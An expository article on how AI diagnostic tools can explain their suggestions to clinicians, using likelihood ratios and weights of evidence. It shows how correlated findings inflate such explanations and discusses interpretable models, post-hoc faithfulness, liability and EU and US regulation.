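# Explaining AI diagnostic suggestions to clinicians, and what correlated evidence does to the explanations

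## How findings change the probability of a disease

A diagnostic support tool is software that uses information about a patient to suggest a diagnosis. Each item of information, such as a symptom, a physical sign, a laboratory result or a feature of an image, is called a finding. Many of these tools also explain their suggestions, often by listing the findings for and against a disease with a score or ratio beside each. These numbers should have a meaning in probability theory, and a reader who knows it can check whether they justify the suggestion. Sometimes they don't, because findings often occur together, and a list that treats related findings as separate evidence can overstate the case for or against a disease.

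### What the tools take in and put out

Some tools output a probability, or a score that stands for one. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore is for hospital patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software reads up to 22 predetermined inputs from the patient's electronic record, computes a risk score and puts the patient into one of four risk categories, according to the letter in which the regulator, FDA (2024), allowed it onto the US market. The FDA says the result must not be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. So the doctor has to combine the score with whatever else she knows, which is a problem in probability even if she doesn't use numbers.

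Other tools produce a list of diagnoses. One is AMIE, a Google chatbot built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which interviews patients by text before they see a clinician. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a physician watched each chat in case it went wrong. The clinician then received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the visit, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. These are respectable results for software that cannot physically examine patients, but the clinicians whose charts supplied the final diagnoses had access to AMIE's list beforehand.

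AI software for imaging often produces a marked picture. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked regions of the image, scoring them from 1 to 98, according to the trade journal AJMC (2026). Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screening caught, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

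None of these outputs is an explanation yet. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist which patch of tissue scored high, but not which features of the patch led to the score.

### One update, worked by hand

In an invented example, a patient comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain, and her doctor suspects appendicitis. Of patients who look like her at this point, 20% have it. That 20% is the prior probability, meaning the probability before new findings are taken into account, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The doctor then learns of three findings: a raised white cell count, a raised C-reactive protein (a blood protein that rises with inflammation), and migration of pain, meaning that the pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right.

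| Finding | Frequency with appendicitis | Frequency without | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised white cells | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Raised C-reactive protein | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Migration of pain | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |

All of these numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not suitable for diagnosing patients.

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. For a raised white cell count, the ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The absence of a finding also has a ratio. A normal white cell count occurs in 20% of patients with appendicitis and 80% of those without, so its ratio is one quarter, and it lowers the odds of appendicitis by the same factor that a raised count raises them. Pain migration is stronger evidence when present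 than when absent, because its presence multiplies the odds by 3 and its absence only halves them.

Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these ratios into a new probability. Write D for the disease and F for the finding. Then

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) / P(F)

and the same formula holds for "no disease", with the same P(F) at the bottom. Divide the first equation by the second and P(F) drops out. What remains is a statement about odds, where odds are a probability divided by its complement:

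posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The patient's prior probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A raised white count multiplies the odds by 4, which gives odds of 1. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability is now 1/2, or 50%.

Counting patients gives the same result as the formula. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have appendicitis, and 160 of those have raised white cells. Of the 800 without appendicitis, 20%, or 160, also have raised white cells. So 320 patients have the finding, and exactly half of them have the disease. If the white cell count had been normal, the odds would have dropped to 0.0625 and the probability to about 6%.

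In the AI-supported group of the MASAI trial, a positive screen has a likelihood ratio of about 54 (the sensitivity, 80.5%, divided by the false-positive rate, 1.5%). Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers (cancers that surfaced after a clear screen) per 1,000 women. Together with the sensitivity, this rate implies that only about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer to begin with. Multiplying odds of 0.008 by 54 gives about 0.43, a probability of about 30%. So most women with a positive screen do not have breast cancer, even though the screen is strong evidence.

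How much a ratio changes the probability of a disease depends on the patient's starting probability, and that varies with the patients the tool monitors. Bayesian Health (2026), a company announcing FDA clearance for software that monitors every hospitalized patient and flags possible sepsis, puts the prevalence of sepsis at 2 to 4% in acute care and 20 to 40% among patients whom doctors already suspect of having it. The company has a commercial interest in these figures. A finding with a ratio of 4 raises a patient's probability of sepsis from 3% to 11%, or from 30% to 63%.

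Multiplying ratios is hard to do in one's head and hard to show in a list, so people who work with evidence often take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, in his survey *Weight of Evidence*, thought the topic almost as important as probability itself. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 4 weighs 6.0 decibans, a ratio of 3 weighs 4.8, and a ratio of one half weighs −3.0. A finding equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and weighs 0. The patient's prior odds of 0.25 are −6.0 on the same scale. Adding 6.0 for the white cells gives a total of zero, which is even odds.

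A test's likelihood ratio often varies between groups of patients. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter on diagnosis, describe a 1992 study by Lachs and colleagues of the urine dipstick as a test for urinary infection. The study split 366 adults by how likely infection had seemed to clinicians from signs and symptoms alone. A positive dipstick had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, and 2.5 in the rest.

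Differences in the severity of the infections may partly explain why the dipstick carries less weight in one group. Newman and Kohn also offer another possible explanation, which matters more here. An inflamed urinary tract makes urination painful and also puts white cells into the urine, which the dipstick detects. A doctor who has already raised her estimate because of the pain has, in effect, used some of the dipstick's evidence before doing the test.

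### When a second finding can be multiplied in

After the white cell count, the invented patient's probability of disease is 50%. She also reports that her pain has migrated, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. The doctor can multiply again only if the findings are conditionally independent, in which case the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the probability to 75%.

Two findings are conditionally independent if, among patients with the disease, one finding tells nothing about the other, and if the same holds separately among patients without the disease. With A and B for the findings:

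P(B given A and D) = P(B given D)

P(B given A and no D) = P(B given no D)

Both lines have to hold. When they do, the ratio of the second finding is the same whether or not the doctor has already seen the first, and the ratios multiply (or the weights add). Newman and Kohn define tests as independent if the ratio for every combination of results is the product of the separate ratios. This has to be true of every combination because the product might be right for one, say both tests positive, by luck.

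Findings can be conditionally independent and still be correlated across all patients. Two findings caused by the same disease almost always are, and this correlation is harmless. The 1,000 patients would show it if white cells and C-reactive protein were conditionally independent. Of the 320 patients with raised white cells, 160 have appendicitis, and 128 of those (80%) would also have raised C-reactive protein. So would 32 (20%) of the 160 without appendicitis, which makes 160 of the 320, or 50%. Among the 680 patients with normal white cells, the same calculation gives 160 with raised C-reactive protein, or 24%.

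In this example, a patient with raised white cells is twice as likely to have a raised C-reactive protein, but only because appendicitis makes both findings more likely. By construction, neither finding carries any information about the other once we know whether the patient has appendicitis. The findings are useful because of this shared link to the disease, and multiplying their likelihood ratios handles the resulting correlation correctly.

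The problem comes from correlation that remains within the groups, and from here on "correlated findings" means that kind. The table of the patient's findings doesn't show it. If 80% of patients with appendicitis have raised white cells and 80% have raised C-reactive protein, the share with both could be anything from 60% to 80%, and would be 64% if the findings were conditionally independent. If 20% of patients without appendicitis have each finding, the share with both could be anything from zero to 20%, and would be 4% under independence. The actual shares can't be worked out from single-finding ratios. They have to be measured by counting how often the findings occur together in each group.

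There are good clinical reasons to expect the count to show that findings are not independent. Newman and Kohn consider departures from independence "probably the rule rather than the exception".

Two findings often reflect the same process in the body. White cells and C-reactive protein both respond to inflammation, which can occur in many places other than the appendix. Newman and Kohn give a similar example with fever and white cells. If a patient with abdominal pain has a fever but no appendicitis, some other illness is causing the fever and is likely to raise the white count too, so false positives on the two findings tend to occur in the same patients.

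Sometimes two findings reflect the same quantity. Bluish skin and a low reading on an oxygen monitor are both signs of too little oxygen in the blood. In Newman and Kohn's example, they have likelihood ratios of 5 and 6 for pneumonia in nursing home residents with fever and cough. A doctor who has already noticed the bluish skin learns little more from the monitor. Jaundice, dark urine, pale stools and a high bilirubin level overlap in the same way in hepatitis.

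In the extreme case, the same fact is recorded twice. A patient's chart may hold a temperature of 38.9 °C in one field and the word "febrile" in a nurse's note. Software that reads both entries has still read only one finding. A tool's score can also overlap with what a doctor reads in the chart. The ImmunoScore already contains up to 22 items from the record, so a doctor who looks at the score and then at one of those items has not seen two separate pieces of evidence.

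Tests that measure quite different things can also be correlated, because patients vary within both the group that has the disease and the group that doesn't. All the tests tend to detect severe disease and miss mild disease. If coronary disease is defined as a narrowing of at least 70%, a patient with a 71% narrowing is more likely than one with a 98% narrowing to have false-negative results on most tests. Similarly, a patient with a 69% narrowing, who counts as disease-free, is much more likely than one with a 10% narrowing to have false-positive results.

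Newman and Kohn give numbers for one such mixture, using data that Cicero and colleagues published in 2004 on 5,556 fetuses. The two findings are ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck and a nasal bone that is not visible. Among chromosomally normal fetuses, the nasal bone was not visible in 2.0% of those with a normal neck measurement and 7.5% of those with a thick one. Among fetuses with Down syndrome, the corresponding figures were 59% and 75%. The findings are therefore not conditionally independent in either group. According to Newman and Kohn, they are associated in normal fetuses because the neck layer thins and the nasal bone hardens as a fetus develops, so a normal fetus that is slightly behind schedule tends to show both signs. Neck fluid and a nasal bone do not look like two measurements of the same thing, so a programmer relying on common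 sense might well have entered them as separate evidence.

### Kinds of explanation

The hand calculation for the invented patient also explains its result. It starts at −6.0 decibans, adds 6.0 for the white cells and arrives at even odds, and the model does nothing else. A model like this, whose computation is simple enough to be read as its explanation, is inherently interpretable. Whether a model qualifies depends partly on its size. A doctor with little time can follow a sum of three weights, but probably not a sum of four thousand.

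Nobody can read Gemini 2.5 Pro that way. Explaining the output of a large language model, or of a network that scores mammograms, requires a second procedure, such as probing the model with altered inputs or generating a paragraph of reasons. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and it can be wrong about the model's computation because it is produced separately.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The table of findings, with its ratios for presence and absence, shows how the model would calculate the probability for any patient. "Her probability went from 20% to 50% because her white cells were raised" explains one case. A doctor treating a patient mostly wants the explanation of the case, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the software has more use for an explanation of the whole model. If the model simply adds up the effects of the findings, anyone can work out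 one explanation from the other. But if the effect of C-reactive protein depends on the white count, its average effect over all patients may not describe any actual patient very well.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. In their example, a component added to a model learns from explanations in text to write out reasons for the model's decisions. This training rewards reasons that sound right but does not guarantee that the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

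Suppose a model in the emergency department gives the invented patient a 75% probability of appendicitis, and the text beside it cites raised white cells and migration of pain. Any surgeon would find this explanation plausible. But suppose the model had actually relied on an existing order for a scan of her abdomen, because patients with such an order in its training data usually had appendicitis. The 75% then partly reflects a colleague's suspicion, and a surgeon who takes it as confirmation cannot tell this from the text.

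This can be tested only up to a point. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot directly observe how a language model reaches its decision, so they rely on indirect measures. These measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

An inherently interpretable model mostly avoids this difficulty because its explanation is the computation itself. The computation can still be wrong, however. For example, a program that multiplied the likelihood ratios for white cells and C-reactive protein without checking how often the two findings occur together could accurately display every step and still give the wrong probability.

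## Why explanations are asked for, and the case against requiring them

Most arguments for explaining diagnostic software depend on somebody checking the steps behind a wrong suggestion and being able to tell which step is wrong. They differ in who does the checking (the doctor, the developer, a court or the patient), and some hold up much better than others.

### Errors in a single case

Suppose a mix-up puts another patient's C-reactive protein result into the record of the woman with abdominal pain. The software's estimate of her probability of appendicitis goes up, and the new number looks plausible. If the software lists the findings it used, her doctor might notice a blood test that nobody ordered.

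The more inputs a program has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong and errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The Sepsis ImmunoScore reads up to 22 inputs from the electronic record. The error rate there may be quite different, but at 1%, about one patient in five would have at least one wrong value.

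A list of inputs also shows what the software left out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many of them don't know it is left out. A doctor likewise has to account for what a score omits without double-counting what it includes. This is probably the best reason to show a doctor the inputs, and it doesn't require showing her the weights.

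Pictures are less useful than lists for helping doctors catch errors. Rudin reproduces two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Like the marks on a mammogram, a heat map gives a radiologist little to disagree with. Even a good list only gives doctors the opportunity to catch errors. A later section covers experiments on whether they do.

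### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project that decided not to use its most accurate ones. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted findings. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

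The project also trained a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The researchers took this rule to the doctors on the project, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors concluded the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often directly to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

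The rule was true of the data but dangerous for the project's purpose, because a hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them low-risk. Caruana points out that an insurer could have used the same rule without trouble to forecast deaths under current care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, since they had learned from similar data. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. So the project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing the weight.

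Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets, which had 46 findings for each of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each finding and a few terms for pairs of findings (a later section explains this). It learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The likely cause is again early and aggressive care, although this still needed checking.

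Deleting asthma from the data does not solve the problem, according to Caruana, who prefers to keep such variables in and edit the model afterwards. One reason is that the dataset also records wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are correlated with asthma, so a model retrained without asthma can attach some of the same effect to them. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes software for editing models of this kind, keeps the trained model and sets the effect of asthma to zero. It calls this edit conservative because one could argue that asthmatics should get a higher risk than average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) mentions the option of adding another variable that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining. If the new variable can absorb the effect of the treatment, the asthma term will probably show the higher risk that doctors expect.

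An edit like this may well lower a model's accuracy on the old data, because asthmatics in that data did survive more often. Anyone choosing between the two models by test accuracy alone might therefore choose the dangerous one.

The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a fault that accuracy figures hide, but weaker evidence that it will reveal most faults. The rules of the 1990s showed only what the rule program had learned, and they missed chest pain. Nobody looked inside the networks. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors know. Double counting produces errors that are harder to spot. If it doubled the weight of a finding that really is dangerous, the curve would still point in the expected direction, and a doctor would probably approve it.

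### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build inherently interpretable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so the original would be unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misrepresents it for the other 10%.

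Even an explanation that predicts the model's output almost perfectly can name the wrong inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race had an effect in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion did not follow. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history, which most programs for predicting reoffending use, are correlated with race. A linear approximation can therefore show an effect of race that is really due to age and criminal history. A post-hoc explanation of a diagnosis can go wrong in the same way whenever two findings are correlated.

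At least for tables of meaningful variables, Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, which she calls a myth. The results of Caruana and colleagues mostly support her.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
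| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model equals or beats both unreadable methods, which combine large numbers of decision trees. Logistic regression is also readable but does worse on both tasks, so a readable model loses accuracy when it is too simple. The additive model for the second task is readable only in a loose sense, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues explain its predictions by showing the six terms that add most to a patient's risk, but they admit that this explanation is incomplete.

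For images and free text, the claim is harder to defend. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. AMIE's task, interviewing patients in ordinary language, looks like a candidate, since there is no obvious readable model that could do it. Rudin also grants that post-hoc explanations have some use in finding faults. In one of her examples, a neural network for X-rays had picked up the word "portable" printed on the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient. She thinks a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this.

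Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes software. The strict one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems easy to justify. Building a good readable model takes expertise and computing time, as Rudin concedes, but developers would at least have to try building one, and hospitals could see how much more accurate the black box is.

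### Responsibility, patients and learning

Doctors answer for their decisions, and it seems unfair to hold them to advice that they can't examine. In English law, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the practice has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a program's better statistics alone do not oblige a doctor to use it or follow it. Berz argues that such a duty arises only if an institution has endorsed the program and the doctor has enough information to judge for herself. This means information about the program before anyone adopts it, and help interpreting its individual outputs afterwards.

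Without that information, the law may encourage doctors to stop judging. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, show this with a simple model of an unexplained system that is right with probability p. If the doctor overrules the system and it was right, she bears the full liability, L. If she agrees with it and it was wrong, she can partly blame the manufacturer and bears only a share, S. In the other two cases she pays nothing. Her expected costs are

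agreeing: (1 − p) × S

overruling: p × L

and agreeing is cheaper whenever p is greater than S / (S + L). If she would bear half of the liability, then S is L/2 and the threshold is one third. It would pay her to agree with a system that is wrong more often than it is right.

The costs in this model are hypothetical. A real doctor has also examined the patient, so she has her own estimate of how likely the system is to be right this time. An explanation can change that estimate. If she sees that the system relied on another patient's blood test, p drops for this patient and overruling becomes the safer choice. This works only if the explanation is faithful.

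The need to inform patients is a weaker argument for requiring explanations than it sounds. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant, along with a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, and the radiologist can't say. Ankolekar thinks a useful explanation for patients could cover the system's recommendation, its confidence and what that means in practice, its known weaknesses and the alternatives. Hardly any of this requires looking inside the model. To explain the 87%, the radiologist needs to know what share of nodules with that score turned out to be cancer. Patients have a strong claim to this kind of information, but it comes from testing the software, which is possible even when the model is completely unreadable. More technical detail would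 probably not help them much, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens already report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information.

Some people also hope to learn from models. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it led her team to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Learning about disease from models is riskier. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the predicted risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might reflect differences in how doctors treat very old patients, or it might be noise. Retraining the model with a correlated finding added or removed would also change the curves.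 The model also predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, so a student learning from it would wrongly conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor has a narrower task than a doctor. She reviews a case after the event, perhaps because a patient has died, and needs a record to establish what the software computed and whether it used the right data.

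For the invented patient, a good record would give the version of the model, the starting probability of 20% and the set of patients that figure came from. It would list the white cell count, the time of the test, the threshold for calling the count raised, and the likelihood ratio of 4 with the study behind it. It would also show the output of 50%, the time it appeared on the screen and what the doctor did next. The auditor can then redo the calculation and check whether the patients in the study resembled those in this emergency department. This check matters because a test's likelihood ratio can differ between groups, as it did for the urine dipstick.

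She also needs to know how the hospital codes its data. In the pneumonia dataset, 91% of the patients have a heart rate of 0. Caruana and colleagues found that 0 stood for any heart rate that was normal or that nobody had measured, and that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. A log entry of "heart rate: 0" is accurate but will mislead anyone who doesn't know this.

None of this requires a readable model. A hospital can store a neural network's inputs and version, and if the developers have controlled any random steps, the auditor can rerun the network and check that she gets the same output. She will then know that the computation took place as recorded, but not whether it made medical sense, which she could also check if the model were a sum of weights.

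An explanation that satisfies a doctor may be useless to an auditor. "Raised white cells and migration of pain suggest appendicitis" is true and helps the doctor, but almost any computation could have produced it. A log of 4,000 terms is excellent material for an audit, but too long for a doctor who has two minutes. Software that has to serve both readers needs to produce both kinds of explanation, and the short one should follow from the long one.

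Secrecy can prevent an audit even when the model is simple. Rudin believes, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. But the law can discourage secrecy. According to Berz, English courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control. A hospital that keeps no logs could therefore lose a case it would have won with them.

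### The case against a requirement

Doctors have never had to know how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because patients who take them do better. They could apply the same standard to software and use it if careful testing shows that it works.

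Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because in theory removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these participants developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. Doctors often can't explain their own judgements either. If a program whose reasoning doctors can't follow finds more cancers than one whose reasoning they can, requiring the second harms patients whose cancers only the first would have found.

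From this point of view, the asthma rule was a sound prediction of who dies under current care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. A trial of the model in its intended role could also have revealed the problem, but only by sending asthmatics home, a risk that reading the rule avoided.

A different objection applies only to post-hoc explanations. A doctor who receives a bare score knows she doesn't understand it, but she may think she does if it comes with three plausible reasons that don't reflect how the software produced it. A legal requirement for explanations could then leave the software as opaque as before and make the doctor less careful. Rudin, the strongest advocate of readable models, would agree with the critics of explanation about post-hoc methods. They disagree when the best readable model is clearly less accurate than a black box.

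*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic reply to the critics and addresses seven criticisms in turn. In response to the comparison with drugs, Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue that software can be both tested and explained. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can show developers that a model is clinically implausible before they start one. This is their best point, and the asthma rule illustrates it. They also doubt the comparison itself, because software may be more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because its users have to know how it can fail. They add that where doctors don't know why a treatment works, researchers should try to find out.

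Another criticism, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to Ghassemi and colleagues, is that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for making a decision about one patient, because the doctor often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. A doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level ought to matter, because the measurement has a meaning of its own. A single pixel doesn't, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't be sure that the software recognised a kidney. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that the explanation credits the right finding, which is doubtful when glucose is correlated with something else in the record.

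Their remaining replies are mostly concessions. They accept that explanations can be unfaithful, that there is no objective measure of a good one, and that doctors tend to believe explanations that confirm what they already thought. They hope for better methods to address the first two problems. For the third they recommend training, arguing that researchers misuse p-values all the time and this is no reason to give up significance testing. They also accept that different users need different explanations, and where readability reduces accuracy, they want people to decide the trade-off case by case.

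This is reasonable, but it defends research into explanations, not a rule that every product must have one. Cinà and colleagues don't really ask for such a rule. They suggest that guidelines could allow explanation techniques without prescribing any, and could require an argument for the one chosen. Their claims have also become more modest. An earlier version, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and claimed that explanations lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing. The 2025 version calls it "a useful tool" and says developers "may" discard models in this way.

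### What the law asks

In the US, a doctor's ability to check the software's recommendations helps determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets several conditions. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads mammograms is still a device however good its explanations are. Software that doesn't meet the conditions is not illegal, but its maker has to deal with the FDA's rules for devices. US law therefore encourages explanations without generally requiring them, but it also gives companies a reason to supply explanations that only appear to show the basis of a recommendation.

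The EU's AI Act directly imposes duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Ankolekar, these will include many medical AI systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to disregard the output and must be aware that users tend to rely on it too much. Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

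Ankolekar reads the Act as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations. But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients but not diagnosis in general. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that a machine makes alone. Most clinical software falls outside this rule because a doctor normally makes the final decision. Ankolekar observes that the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

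The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Ankolekar notes that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. Rudin had already complained that the GDPR left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The American test has a similar gap, because the basis a clinician reviews can have little to do with how the model computed its suggestion.

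Faithfulness would not be enough in any case. As worded, these provisions do not require a developer to check whether white cell count and C-reactive protein are separate evidence before adding their weights.

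## Likelihood ratios and weights of evidence as an explanation

The most direct way to explain a diagnosis is to print the calculation that produced it. A program that multiplies likelihood ratios can show this as an evidence ledger, which starts with the prior, has one line for each finding and ends with the posterior.

### The ledger

The invented patient with abdominal pain has a 20% prior probability of appendicitis, or −6.0 decibans. She has a raised white cell count, a raised C-reactive protein and migration of pain. If the three findings are conditionally independent, the program can add their weights.

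| Entry | Weight (decibans) | Running total | Odds | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | −6.0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Raised white cells | +6.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 50% |
| Raised C-reactive protein | +6.0 | +6.0 | 4 | 80% |
| Migration of pain | +4.8 | +10.8 | 12 | 92% |

Dividing a total by ten and raising 10 to that power converts it back into odds. A total of 10.8 gives odds of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, or 92%. White cells and C-reactive protein may not be independent evidence, though, so the next section tests this figure.

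Under independence, a finding's weight is the same whenever the program enters it, but the number of percentage points it adds also depends on what the program has already counted. In this table, white cells add 30 points and migration of pain adds 12. If the program had entered migration first, it would have raised the probability from 20% to 43%, which is 23 points. The weight of migration is 4.8 decibans in either position.

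Evidence against the disease appears with a minus sign. If the patient's pain had not migrated, the last line would be −3.0, the total would be 3.0 and the probability 67%. If nobody had asked her about migration, there would be no line for it and the probability would stay at 80%. A good ledger distinguishes these cases, which is impossible if the hospital's data use the same code for "normal" and "not measured".

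### From Peirce to Pathfinder

People have discovered this method several times. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1878 Peirce noted that logarithms of likelihood ratios add up, called them weights of evidence and argued that they are a natural way to express beliefs. Alan Turing discovered the method independently and used it to break German naval codes in the Second World War. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, developed it in books and papers from 1950 onwards.

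Early medical programs often used something similar to weights of evidence without calling it probability. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatment. Each of its rules, such as "if the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, it is *Staphylococcus*", had a certainty factor between −1 and 1. The factor represented a change in belief, so it was closer to a weight of evidence than to a probability.

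MYCIN's creators had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative factor as the share of the existing belief that it removes. Heckerman showed that under this definition the final probability depends on the order of the evidence. For example, if a hypothesis has a probability of 40% and two findings have factors of 0.7 and −0.5, applying the positive finding first raises the probability to 82% and then lowers it to 41%. Applying the negative finding first lowers it to 20% and then raises it to 76%.

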